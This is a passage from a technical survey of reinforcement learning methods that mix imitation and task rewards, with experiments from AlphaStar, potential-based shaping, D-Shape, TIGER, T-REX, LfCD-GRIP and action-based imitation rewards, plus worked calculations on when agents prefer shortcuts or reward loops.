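Another remedy is to use the two rewards in separate episodes. Wang, Mungai and colleagues did this in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (RAI Institute, 2026). They trained a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall to jump onto a box, climb onto it and climb down, using one video of a person for each skill. In an imitation episode, the simulated robot starts from a state in the recording and gets a tracking reward. In a task episode, it starts somewhere else, has to reach a randomly chosen position and gets no reward for resembling the person. Training begins mostly with imitation episodes, and the share of task episodes grows as the robot's tracking improves.

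A single policy handles both kinds of episode. It receives only the robot's state and the target's position, not the recording or a clock, so it can use what it learns from imitation in task episodes. If the same situation occurred in both kinds of episode, the policy would still have to compromise between the two rewards. But most task episodes start in situations that the recording doesn't contain, where only the task reward applies.

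Wang and colleagues measured how often each policy succeeded from the usual starting position and from altered ones. For the two skills that begin with a walk, they moved the start by up to two metres and turned the robot by up to 45 degrees. The first figure in each cell is for the usual start, and the second is for altered starts.

| Training | Jump onto the box | Climb onto the box | Climb down |
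|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of episode, gradual shift | 100% / 62% | 100% / 76% | 100% / 98% |
| Both kinds of episode, no gradual shift | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 96% / 69% |
| Imitation episodes only | 99% / 27% | 97% / 53% | 91% / 70% |
| Task episodes only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 97% |
| Task only, with a detailed hand-written reward | 100% / 54% | 100% / 53% | 91% / 91% |

Imitation was enough for the situation in the video but often failed elsewhere. The team observed one reason in a separate system that tracks the recording while it runs. When the robot started too close to the box, it tried to jump backwards to return to its position in the recording. The simple task reward was too sparse for the robot to discover jumping or climbing, so it rushed at the box. The order of training also mattered, because mixing imitation and task episodes from the beginning taught the robot to walk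 but not to jump or climb.

The last row shows that careful reward design can replace the recording, at least from the usual start. The agent without a recording was also much faster than the one with both kinds of episode. It often finished in about two seconds, while the recorded movements usually take ten, and it got down from a 50 cm box by jumping off. But it succeeded less often from unfamiliar starting positions. For a real robot weighing 35 kg, that success rate and a gentle landing probably matter more than speed.

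### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In some applications, the designer also wants the agent to resemble the expert. Racing engineers use simulated drivers to compare car setups. A program that sets a record with movements no human would make is of little use to them, because the car has to suit a human driver. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, therefore looked for the fastest policy that stays sufficiently close to the lines professionals drive.

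The task reward is the distance covered along the track in each step. The tracking reward depends on the distance to the nearest point of the professional's line, regardless of timing, so driving the same line faster does not reduce it. The designer sets a minimum average tracking reward. During training, the program raises the weight on the tracking reward when the agent falls short of the minimum and lowers it when the agent exceeds the minimum. If the expert meets the minimum, the best policy that also meets it does at least as well on the task as the expert, since the expert's own behaviour is one of the permitted options. This is the same guarantee as in the first inequality, but the designer chooses a permitted deviation, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

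The method also predicts the car's path over the next few moments and rewards the agent for the predicted progress and closeness. This is the "receding horizon" of the title. In racing, entering a corner slightly too fast may not push the car off its line until seconds later, and the prediction lets the reward reflect the mistake sooner.

Ju and colleagues compared the automatic weight with two fixed ones, which they had chosen after seeing the automatic result:

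| Imitation weight | Lap time | Average distance from the reference line |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 66.12 s | 0.38 m |
| Fixed at 1.6 | 66.23 s | 0.27 m |
| Automatic | 66.16 s | 0.26 m |

With the automatic weight, the car stayed as close to the line as it did with the high fixed weight and drove almost as fast as it did with the low one. The differences are small, but in professional qualifying less than 0.2 seconds typically separates first place from second.

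A fixed weight also didn't work equally well on every track. With the weight that had worked best on the first track, a simpler agent without the prediction strayed from the line by an average of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.73 metres on three tracks. The agent with the automatic weight averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 metres on all three. On the third track, straying further let the simpler agent lap 0.37 seconds faster.

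Imitation could help with the task itself, as it did with DeepMimic's kick. When Ju and colleagues removed the imitation reward, the agent's laps were about 0.14 seconds slower, although it was free to take any line. Imitating the professionals' lines had evidently led it to faster driving than it found by itself.

The agent also improved on the recordings at two points on the track, where the human driver lifted off the accelerator before braking. The agent kept accelerating and then braked more effectively. Ju and colleagues attribute the driver's hesitation to disturbances on the track. This is a gain over one recorded lap and doesn't establish that the agent is faster than the driver. But it shows how an agent can improve on an expert within narrow limits, by driving almost the same line without losing time where the expert did.

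### Human strategies in AlphaStar

AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known agent to combine rewards for winning and for imitating people. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server.

A game of StarCraft takes thousands of actions, and the reward for winning comes only at the end. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. Flying units might be better, but if it builds a few and handles them clumsily, it loses more often and stops building them. To keep the agent trying such strategies, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, sampled build orders (the sequence of the first 20 buildings and units a player makes) from human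 games. The agent received the build order as an input and earned extra reward for following it. A second reward depended on how closely the types of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game matched those in the human game. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time, and in other training games the agent could choose its own strategy. It also played without a prescribed strategy when it faced humans online.

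These rewards track the expert only loosely. They favour a human choice of what to build, but leave it to the agent how to fight with it. AlphaStar also used human data in two other ways. Its training started from a clone of human players, and a penalty discouraged it from choosing actions with very different probabilities from the clone's. Vinyals and colleagues added these elements one at a time in a simplified setting, with one map and one of the game's three factions:

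| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders and unit choices | 1,540 |

Rewarding AlphaStar for following human build orders and unit choices added 140 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly 69% of games against the version without those rewards. The penalty for departing from the cloned policy added 380 points. The rewards for human strategies therefore helped but were not the main reason for AlphaStar's strength. Reinforcement learning alone improved the clone by only 84 points, so the agent evidently needed the human data during training as well as at the start.

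AlphaStar outperformed its clone, which ranked above 84% of players. Whether it outperformed its experts depends on which experts are meant. Most of the 971,000 recorded games it imitated came from the top 22% of players, rated above 3,500. The final agents for the three factions were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. But Vinyals and colleagues had refined the clone on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, and two of the three agents finished below that level. All three finished below Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the team, who was rated about 6,336.

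## Rewarding progress along the expert's path

With a tracking reward, an agent earns reward for as long as it stays near the expert, so it loses reward if it takes a shortcut to save time. A *progress reward* instead depends on how much closer to a target the agent gets. The agent earns reward by moving towards the target, earns little or no reward by standing still, and loses about as much by moving away as it gained by approaching.

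The penalty for moving away is essential. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward again on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

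The slides explain a paper of the same name, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid such problems. The designer chooses any function φ of the state, called the *potential*, and adds

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the task reward at every step, where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. For a robot arm that imitates an expert, φ could measure how far along the expert's path the arm has come. This method, *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged whatever function the designer chooses.

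### Why the added rewards cancel

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Shaping adds the following to its return:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γφ(s_N) − φ(s_{N−1})]

The first bracket contributes +γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every other potential between the first and the last, which leaves

γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

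If the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends, only −φ(s₀) remains, which depends on a starting state the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. In an episode that never ends, γᴺφ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows if φ is bounded and γ is below 1, so the result is the same.

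Suppose the expert's route has three steps, the potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 and 0.8 on the way and 0 at the end, and γ is 0.95:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward | Added reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.800 | −0.722 |

The discounted rewards add up to zero because the negative reward at the last step cancels the positive rewards the agent received early on. An agent that reaches the goal through states with a potential of 0 receives neither, so its total is also zero.

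Making the potential ten times as large makes every added reward ten times as large, but the total is still zero. In a mixed reward with weight ς on the shaping term, a shortcut therefore stays better than the expert's route at any weight below 1. For the 12-step route and the 8-step shortcut, the difference from a tracking reward is large. With ς = 0.1 and a potential of 0 at the start:

| Behaviour | Mixed return with tracking reward | Mixed return with shaping |
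|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Expert's route | 1.36 | 0.49 |
| Back and forth on the route forever | **1.90** | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who uses such a reward therefore has to know something about the task to rule this out.

### The potential at the end of an episode

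The proof fails if the potential isn't zero where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. With γ = 0.95 these are 109.5 and 950, so the agent chooses the end state with no reward.

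Earlier advice was to give no shaping reward for the final step, but Grześ points out that this moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the end. The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must also be set to zero when an episode stops because time has run out. Suppose a robot arm's potential rises to 1 as it nears an object, and the designer sets it to zero on delivery but not at the time limit of 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, an arm that hovers beside the object until time runs out keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, as much as it would have earned by delivering the object at the last moment.

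### What shaping does change

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can only help the agent find that policy sooner. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by φ(s). The potential therefore works as a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent gradually corrects through experience.

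A potential taken from an expert who makes a detour is a bad first guess that initially draws the agent to the detour. The larger the potential, the more experience the agent needs to correct its estimates. The shortcut is still the better route whatever the potential's weight, but the agent is not guaranteed to find it in the available training time.

The ideal potential of a state is the highest return that any policy can earn from there. With this potential, the best action has a shaped reward of zero if its outcome is certain, and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Even this potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. An agent whose value estimates started at 0 soon found a short route, but agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on one after 100,000 steps.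 When the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, the first action the agent tries turns out better than estimated, and the agent tends to stick with it.

The factor γ can also turn small improvements into penalties. If a step raises the potential from 0.800 to 0.805 and γ is 0.99, the added reward is 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800 ≈ −0.003. Some designers therefore leave out γ and reward the difference φ(s′) − φ(s), which is positive for any progress but no longer comes with the guarantee.

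### Potentials made from demonstrations

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built the potential from an expert's recording. Each pair of state and action has a potential of 1 if it appears in the recording, and the potential falls towards 0 as the nearest recorded state with the same action gets further away. They compare this to a landscape with mountain ranges along the recorded routes and flat plains elsewhere. An extension of the 1999 proof covers potentials that depend on actions as well as states.

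They tested the method on a version of Super Mario Bros. with four demonstrators. A poorly trained agent averaged 962 points, a script that always moved right and sometimes jumped averaged 1,250, a person 1,924 and a near-optimal agent 2,619. In each of 100 trials per demonstrator, the learner had one recorded run. Whichever demonstrator supplied the run, it learned faster than an agent with the task reward alone. By the end of training, it also did much better than a decision tree trained to copy the recording. But other reinforcement learners reached similar final scores, so the method's advantage over them was faster learning.

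In the Mario experiment, Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the agent's initial estimates, which worked better there than also adding the shaping reward. They did both in a second task, which was to balance a pole on a cart. A short recording was enough for near-optimal balancing, but with the longest recordings the clone did better than the shaped agent. The demonstrator made a random move 5% of the time. The clone's decision tree smoothed these moves out, while the potential encouraged the agent to try them.

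Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, needed only one recording of the expert's states, without actions. Their agent had to walk from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner. The grids had sides of 10, 20 or 30 squares, each step cost one point, and the episode ended at the goal or after 500 steps. At every step, the policy receives the next square in the recording as a target. The potential is minus the number of steps between the agent and that target:

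φ(s, g) = −d(s, g)

where g is the target. Because the potential covers both the agent's position and the target, the agent also gains or pays when the target moves on to the next square, and the terms still cancel. D-Shape gets further use out of each episode by relabelling it, that is, by treating squares the agent did reach as if they had been its targets. In the experiments, much of the improvement in learning speed came from the shaping reward and the rest from relabelling.

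Three of the four recordings were deliberately bad, ending at a wrong square up to 6 steps from the goal on the two smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. Wang, Warnell and Stone trained the agent 30 times in each condition, and it learned to reach the goal in the fewest possible steps with all four recordings. For comparison, they trained an agent with a plain reward for closeness, equal to minus the distance times a weight. With a well-chosen weight, this agent also learned the best route, but more slowly. With a weight of 25, the largest of the three they tried, it moved away from the best policy during training.

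A rough calculation suggests why a large weight causes trouble. Suppose the recording on the smallest grid stops after 12 steps, 6 squares short of the goal, and its last square remains the target. An agent that waits there until the time limit loses 488 points for the remaining steps and none for distance. An agent that walks on to the goal loses 6 points for its steps and 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 times the weight for its distance from the target. Without discounting, waiting loses fewer points once the weight exceeds about 23. With shaping, the agent also loses points as it leaves the target, but it regains them all at the goal, where the potential resets to zero.

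The bad recordings never reach the goal, so any agent that reaches it outperforms them. The more useful finding is that these misleading recordings didn't stop the agent from finding the best route. The good recording already showed a shortest route, so the agent could not outperform it. Many other routes were equally short and would have earned the same task reward, but the recording led the agent to mostly follow the one it showed, along two edges of the grid.

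### Progress towards a clone's next target

A recording offers no obvious target when the agent is in a state unlike any that the expert visited. A cloned policy can propose an action in any state, although its errors add up if it acts alone for long. Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use a clone to set targets that are only a few steps away. Their method, TIGER, trains robot arms that otherwise have only a sparse task reward:

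- The clone looks at the current camera images and predicts the next 20 actions.
- A program works out where these actions would move the gripper. It allows for the arm's controller, which carries out commands late and not quite in full.
- The predicted position and orientation of the gripper after 10 steps become the target.
- The agent acts for 10 steps under its own policy, which receives the target as an input. At each step it earns a reward for the change in its alignment with the target.
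- The clone then makes a new prediction from wherever the arm has ended up, so its errors can't build up over the whole episode.

The alignment m lies between 0 and 1:

m = exp(−5 × distance) × exp(−10 × angle)

When distance is measured in metres, a correctly oriented gripper 10 cm from its target has an alignment of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. Moving onto the target earns the remaining 0.39.

This resembles potential-based shaping, but it differs in three ways, and any one of them would be enough to break the proof. First, the reward is m′ − m, without the γ. It can be rewritten as

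m′ − m = (γm′ − m) + (1 − γ)m′

The first part is proper shaping and the second is a small tracking reward, worth 1% of the alignment per step at γ = 0.99. TIGER also doesn't penalize the agent when its target changes. Suppose the agent has reached an alignment of 1 and the new target is 10 cm further on. Its alignment drops to 0.61. D-Shape would deduct the difference, but TIGER doesn't, so the agent can earn another 0.39 with every new target, and a longer episode brings more targets. Finally, TIGER doesn't set the alignment to zero when the episode ends.

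Asayesh and colleagues therefore choose the weights so that the total guidance reward an agent can collect in a failed episode stays below about two thirds of the reward for success. On the real robot, success earns 10, so the limit is about 6.7, and a full unit of alignment earns 1. The longest real-robot task allows 150 steps, enough for 15 targets, which at 0.39 each add up to 5.9.

The limit makes success worth more than failure, but the agent may still prefer a slower successful route because it passes more targets. Discounting usually makes the faster route worth more. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 80 steps instead of 120 raises the discounted reward for success from 3.0 to 4.5, while the four extra targets on the slower route add only about 0.5. In tests on two simulated tasks, the exact limit made little difference as long as the guidance stayed below the reward for success. Results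 were slightly worse when the guidance could reach twice that reward.

Before the agent starts to practise, TIGER also trains it on the recordings. Standard methods for this stage lower the estimated value of any action that the recordings don't contain, because the agent has no evidence about it. TIGER lowers the value less if the action would move the gripper towards the clone's target.

Asayesh and colleagues compared TIGER with the clone and with IBRL (Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning), an earlier method in which a clone suggests actions to a learning agent. TIGER used IBRL as its underlying algorithm here, so the last two columns differ only in what TIGER adds.

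| Task | Clone | IBRL | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid puts a cylinder into a shape sorter | 10% | 78% | 93% |
| ToolHang: simulated arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it | 50% | 0% | 79% |
| Real arm inserts an object into a stationary slot | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Real arm inserts an object into a rotating slot | 10% | 77.5% | 90% |

The simulated results are averages over five training runs. The real-robot experiments used only two runs per method, and the IBRL figures come from the better run because the other never reached the rotating slot. The 12.5-point lead over IBRL on that task is therefore weak evidence about the methods in general, but the 80-point lead over the clone is too large to dismiss.

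IBRL also beat the clone by a wide margin on every task in the table except ToolHang. In shape sorting, IBRL gained 68 percentage points over the clone, while TIGER gained 83. Most of TIGER's gain on that task thus came from letting an agent practise for the task reward with a clone's help, and a smaller part came from the progress reward and the special preparation. On two simpler simulated tasks, assembling parts and closing a box, IBRL and TIGER performed equally well.

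ToolHang is the exception. In the first stage of training, the clone carries out the first 150 steps and the agent takes over just before the insertion. Once the agent succeeds half the time, it has to perform the whole task. IBRL reached 50% after 470,000 steps but finished at 0%, probably because it couldn't adapt to the change. TIGER's result also depended on the underlying algorithm. When Asayesh and colleagues combined it with RLPD instead, it succeeded in only 21% of ToolHang trials, fewer than the clone did.

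The clone's guidance was useful even where the clone nearly always failed. In shape sorting, it mostly failed at the final insertion, so its targets for reaching, grasping and carrying the cylinder were still good. For the slot, the team recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control with the slot fixed at various angles, so the clone had no examples of following a moving slot. The agent learned to do this in about three hours of practice, which began with fixed angles and ended with continuous rotation. Besides the progress reward, it earned the task reward whenever an infrared sensor detected that the object was fully inserted.

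TIGER beat a cloned copy of the expert in all four tasks. Nobody tested how well the human operators could fill a rotating slot by remote control, so we can't tell from these results whether the agent outperformed them. On two other simulated tasks with human demonstrations, the trained agents did finish in fewer steps than the recorded demonstrations.

### Progress rewards without a task reward

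Without a task reward, exact potential-based shaping gives every policy the same return, −φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another. A progress reward can define a task only if the agent keeps the reward it has accumulated when it reaches the end.

One early method rewarded the agent for passing checkpoints taken from an expert's video. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained agents on three difficult Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, using videos of people playing them. The videos differ from the agent's screen in size and colour, and they don't show which buttons the player pressed. Aytar and colleagues first trained a network to predict how far apart in time two frames of a video are, and to match frames with sounds. To do this well, the network has to represent what is happening in the game and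 ignore superficial differences. They then placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of one video and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 whenever its own screen came close enough to the next checkpoint in the network's representation.

The agent can collect each checkpoint only once, so it earns nothing by going back and forth. It doesn't have to keep to the player's pace, but it has to collect the checkpoints roughly in order, since only the next two count at any moment. If a shortcut bypasses two checkpoints in a row, the agent can't collect any later ones until it goes back. The reward therefore allows the agent to run the same route faster but discourages it from taking a different one.

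The agents exceeded "human-level performance" on all three games, even without reward from the game. That standard is a reference score for human players, not the score of the player in the video. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) say in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that the method depends on high-scoring demonstrations and cannot outperform them.

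Brown and colleagues wanted an agent that could, and used additional information to achieve it. Their method, T-REX, starts with several recordings that someone has ranked from worst to best. A network learns a reward for each state such that better recordings get higher totals. If the totals of recordings i and j are Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's probability that j is the better one is

exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

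For example, totals of 3 and 5 give a probability of 0.88. Training makes these probabilities agree with the ranking, and a reinforcement learner then maximises the learned reward.

Suppose three recordings show a simulated robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, ranked from worst to best. A reward that keeps growing with speed fits this ranking and is higher still at 6 metres per second, faster than any recording. A reward that stops growing at 3 metres per second fits equally well, so only experiments can show whether the network learns a reward that keeps increasing for performance better than the recordings. Brown and colleagues found that it usually did, and on Atari games and simulated robots the agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

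The benchmark here is the best recorded trajectory. For the simulated robots, the demonstrators were early versions of an agent in training. Brown and colleagues kept only its worst runs, between 9 and 40 of them, and ranked these by their true task return. The learner never received the task reward directly, but the ranking indicated which runs had earned more.

D-REX, a follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum, needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions and assumes that noisier runs are worse. The reward it learns from this ranking can favour behaviour better than the demonstrator's, and in their experiments the agents surpassed the demonstrators. The assumption suits experts whose faults resemble random noise better than it suits an expert who is slow for a consistent reason.

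### Experts limited by a joystick

A person who steers a robot arm with a simple joystick is a good example of a consistently slow expert. The arm can move in all directions at once, but the person can only move it along one axis at a time. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, developed a method for such experts, LfCD-GRIP (Learning from Constrained Demonstrations with Goal-proximity Reward Interpolation). It has no task reward. A network f learns from the recordings how near each state is to the goal, and the agent earns the change in nearness:

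r = f(s′) − f(s)

For a recorded state k steps before the end of the demonstration, the network learns a nearness of δᵏ. With δ = 0.95, the final state has a nearness of 1 and a state 20 steps earlier has 0.36. The network isn't trained on the recorded actions, so the agent can use movements that the joystick didn't allow.

Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to f(s_N) − f(s₀), so every route to the goal earns the same total. With discounting, earlier progress is worth more. If the nearness f rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 and γ is 0.95, the total is about 0.67 for a route of 8 steps and 0.61 for one of 12. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to be faster than the expert, even though the demonstrations are its only source of reward.

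Earlier versions of this reward assign a nearness of zero to every state outside the recordings, to prevent the network from extrapolating. An agent therefore loses all its accumulated progress when it leaves the expert's route, so it stays on the route even when a shortcut would rejoin it a few steps later.

LfCD-GRIP instead fills in the missing values from the agent's own attempts. The program evaluates each state several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results vary no more than they do for the expert's states, it treats the value as reliable. When an attempt passes through two reliable states, the program interpolates between them. Suppose the agent leaves the expert's route 20 steps before the goal and rejoins it four steps later at a point only 8 steps before the goal:

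| Steps since leaving the route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed steps to the goal | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Nearness | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The states on the shortcut now have sensible values, and each step earns several times the 0.02 that the first step along the expert's route would have earned. Early in training, the program sets most interpolated values to zero because the network is still unreliable. When Li and colleagues left out this precaution in a task of picking up an object, the agent didn't learn to complete it.

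In a simple grid world, the expert could move only horizontally and vertically and took 32 steps to reach the goal. The agent could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. None of the other methods got below 32. In a maze where the expert could accelerate only a tenth as hard as the agent, the expert took 264 steps and the agent took 103. The agent outperformed the expert in both cases, but it used moves or power that the expert didn't have.

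The interpolation mattered much more in the grid than in the maze. Without it, an agent with the same kind of progress reward still finished the maze in 113 steps, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress and letting the agent accelerate harder. Li and colleagues also added a penalty for each step to this simpler reward, and the best of the three penalties they tried gave 111 steps.

For a test on a real robot arm, people used a game controller to record 550 demonstrations of a simulated arm grasping and lifting a cube. On the real arm, a clone of these demonstrations took 100 seconds per trial and LfCD-GRIP took 12. The paper's abstract describes this as 10 times faster, but the ratio is about 8.3. Li and colleagues don't report how long the operators took with the controller, but the agent was probably faster than they were too, because the clone reproduced their slow, one-axis-at-a-time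 movements. The operators could presumably have picked up the cube by hand in a second or two.

LfCD-GRIP works only for tasks with a definite goal state, which it takes from the last state of each demonstration. D-Shape's agent could recover from demonstrations that stopped at the wrong square because it also had a task reward. With the same demonstrations, an agent with only LfCD-GRIP's reward would learn a fast route to the wrong square.

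## Rewarding agreement with the expert's actions

A recording shows only what the expert did in the states it visited. If the expert is a program, the training software can also run it on any other state to get its action. Thumm and colleagues used this in their *action-based imitation reward*. At every step, the agent and the expert, a hand-written controller, each choose an action for the agent's current state. The robot carries out only the agent's action, and the agent earns extra reward if the two actions are close.

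### How the reward works

The agent's reward at each step is

r = (1 − ς) r_task + ς × 2^(−κ‖a − a_E‖)

where a is the agent's action, a_E is the expert's action in the same state and ‖a − a_E‖ is the distance between them. This is the same weighted sum as with a tracking reward, and Thumm and colleagues kept the weight ς far below 1. Identical actions earn 1 before weighting, and the value halves with every additional distance of 1/κ. If 1/κ is 2 cm, a gripper movement that ends 2 cm from the expert's choice earns 0.5, and one that ends 6 cm away earns 0.125.

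The expert's answers contain the same random disturbances as its recordings. If these disturbances shift the answers equally often in either direction, they cancel out, as they do for a clone, because the agent earns the highest average reward by choosing the middle of the expert's answers.

Suppose the arm drops the object halfway to the target. If the expert never dropped it, the recordings don't show what to do next, and a tracking reward draws the arm back to the recorded path with an empty gripper. A controller that always moves the gripper towards the object still outputs a sensible action. In *AdaDexTrack*, Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that once a robot hand deviates from a fixed path, its policy chases the recording, its movements become more aggressive, its grip becomes unstable and it drifts further away.

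This reward requires the expert to be available throughout training, which Thumm and colleagues note is often impossible in manipulation tasks. A clone can replace the expert, as in the progress reward of Asayesh and colleagues, but it is least reliable in states far from the recordings it was trained on. Querying the expert can also take too long. Adalibieke and colleagues had trained a large set of specialist controllers, but for this reason they cloned the controllers' recordings instead of querying them about every new state.

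An action-based reward also makes shortcuts less costly. Take the earlier example of the expert's 12-step route and the 8-step shortcut. Under the tracking reward, the agent earns nothing while it is off the expert's route. Under the action-based reward, it may have to disagree with the expert only at the start of the shortcut. Suppose it disagrees for two steps, after which the expert would also continue along the shortcut. If agreement earns 1 and disagreement 0, the critical weights are:

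| | Tracking reward | Action-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers the shortcut if ς is below | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Agent prefers never to finish if ς is above | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The action-based reward can be weighted about twice as heavily in both cases before it causes problems. It is still available at every step, so an agent that finishes early gives up some reward. The agent that never finishes stops just before the goal, then repeatedly steps back against the expert's advice and forward again in agreement with it.

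### The human-robot gym experiment

Thumm and colleagues tested the reward on six of the eight tasks in their benchmark. The simulated arm works next to a person whose movements come from motion-capture recordings. A safety program stops the arm before a collision. In handovers, it instead slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before the arm touches the person.

Thumm and colleagues compared four agents, all trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and keeps its policy partly random to keep exploring. The first had only the task reward. The second also started its episodes from states in the expert's recordings. The third used these starting states and a tracking reward, and the fourth used the action-based reward. The researchers trained each agent five times with different random seeds and tested it every 200,000 steps.

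| Task | Task reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | Dense | Solved, but the expert didn't help |
| Pick and place | Sparse | Action-based agent beat the expert, with nearly 100% success |
| Lift an object together with a person | Dense | Partly solved, but the expert didn't help |
| Hand an object to a person | Sparse, delayed | Partly solved |
| Take an object from a person | Sparse, delayed | Unsolved |
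| Stack objects together with a person | Sparse, delayed | Unsolved |

With sparse rewards, the action-based agent did at least as well as the agent with the tracking reward. The tracking reward did not significantly improve on reference states alone, so the recordings evidently helped mostly by letting the agent start in useful states. With dense rewards, neither imitation reward helped. Thumm and colleagues suggest that a dense reward already contains much the same information as an imitation reward. For example, a reward for approaching the target favours nearly the same movements that a controller steering towards it would make.

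In this experiment, the agent outperformed its expert most clearly on pick and place, but that was one task out of six, and the expert was a simple controller. The paper doesn't specify whether the expert's actions in the comparison included the added disturbances. If they did, the agent may have gained part of its lead just by moving more steadily.

It is also hard to say how much the action-based reward itself contributed. An agent that maximised only this reward would copy the expert, so any improvement beyond the expert's level must come from the task reward. The action-based reward probably helped the agent reach its first successes. But Thumm and colleagues mention reference states only for the second and third agents. If the fourth started its episodes in the ordinary way, it differed from the third in its starting states as well as its reward.

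Finally, they never ran behaviour cloning, which they rejected in one sentence based on a survey, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have outperformed a cloned policy. Cloning might have done well here, since the recordings include disturbances and the controller could have supplied the correct action for every recorded state. DAgger, which collects the expert's actions in states the learner reaches, would have been just as feasible.

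### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison. Two newer benchmarks for robots that work around people, *HARP-Bench* (2026) and *HRIBench* (2026), mainly evaluate policies trained on recordings. HARP-Bench includes scripted experts, but uses them as a reference for what is achievable, not as a source of reward.

In the closest related work, *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play nine browser games using only screenshots and the state of the keyboard and mouse. For each game, they wrote an expert program that reads the game's internal state. After a cloning stage, the model played the games itself and proposed several actions in each state, and training favoured those that agreed best with the expert's. The model succeeded in 57.8% of attempts over 45 tasks, compared with 93.0% for the experts when the demonstrations were recorded.

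This agent had two disadvantages compared with the robot arm. It had no separate reward for winning at this stage, so it had no incentive to do better than the expert. It also had to infer from the screen what the expert could read directly. Rewarding simple agreement has another weakness in the games. The expert does nothing in 93.2% of the recorded steps, so an agent that never presses a key almost always agrees with it but still runs into the first obstacle. Zhou and colleagues therefore used simulation to estimate how much a mistake would matter in each state, and gave critical states more weight.

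Ross and Bagnell describe a more extreme case, in which a car learns to drive along a cliff and is judged only by how well it agrees with an expert driver. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would steer straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. Driving off the cliff immediately can therefore produce better agreement than staying on a difficult road. If agreement is its only reward, a reinforcement learner has a direct incentive to do this, because it can choose which states it visits.

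### What a disagreement costs

A better measure of a disagreement is how much it changes the result. Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected total cost if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert then finishes the task. If J is again the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, then

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σₜ E[Q_E(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Q_E(sₜ, π_E(sₜ))]

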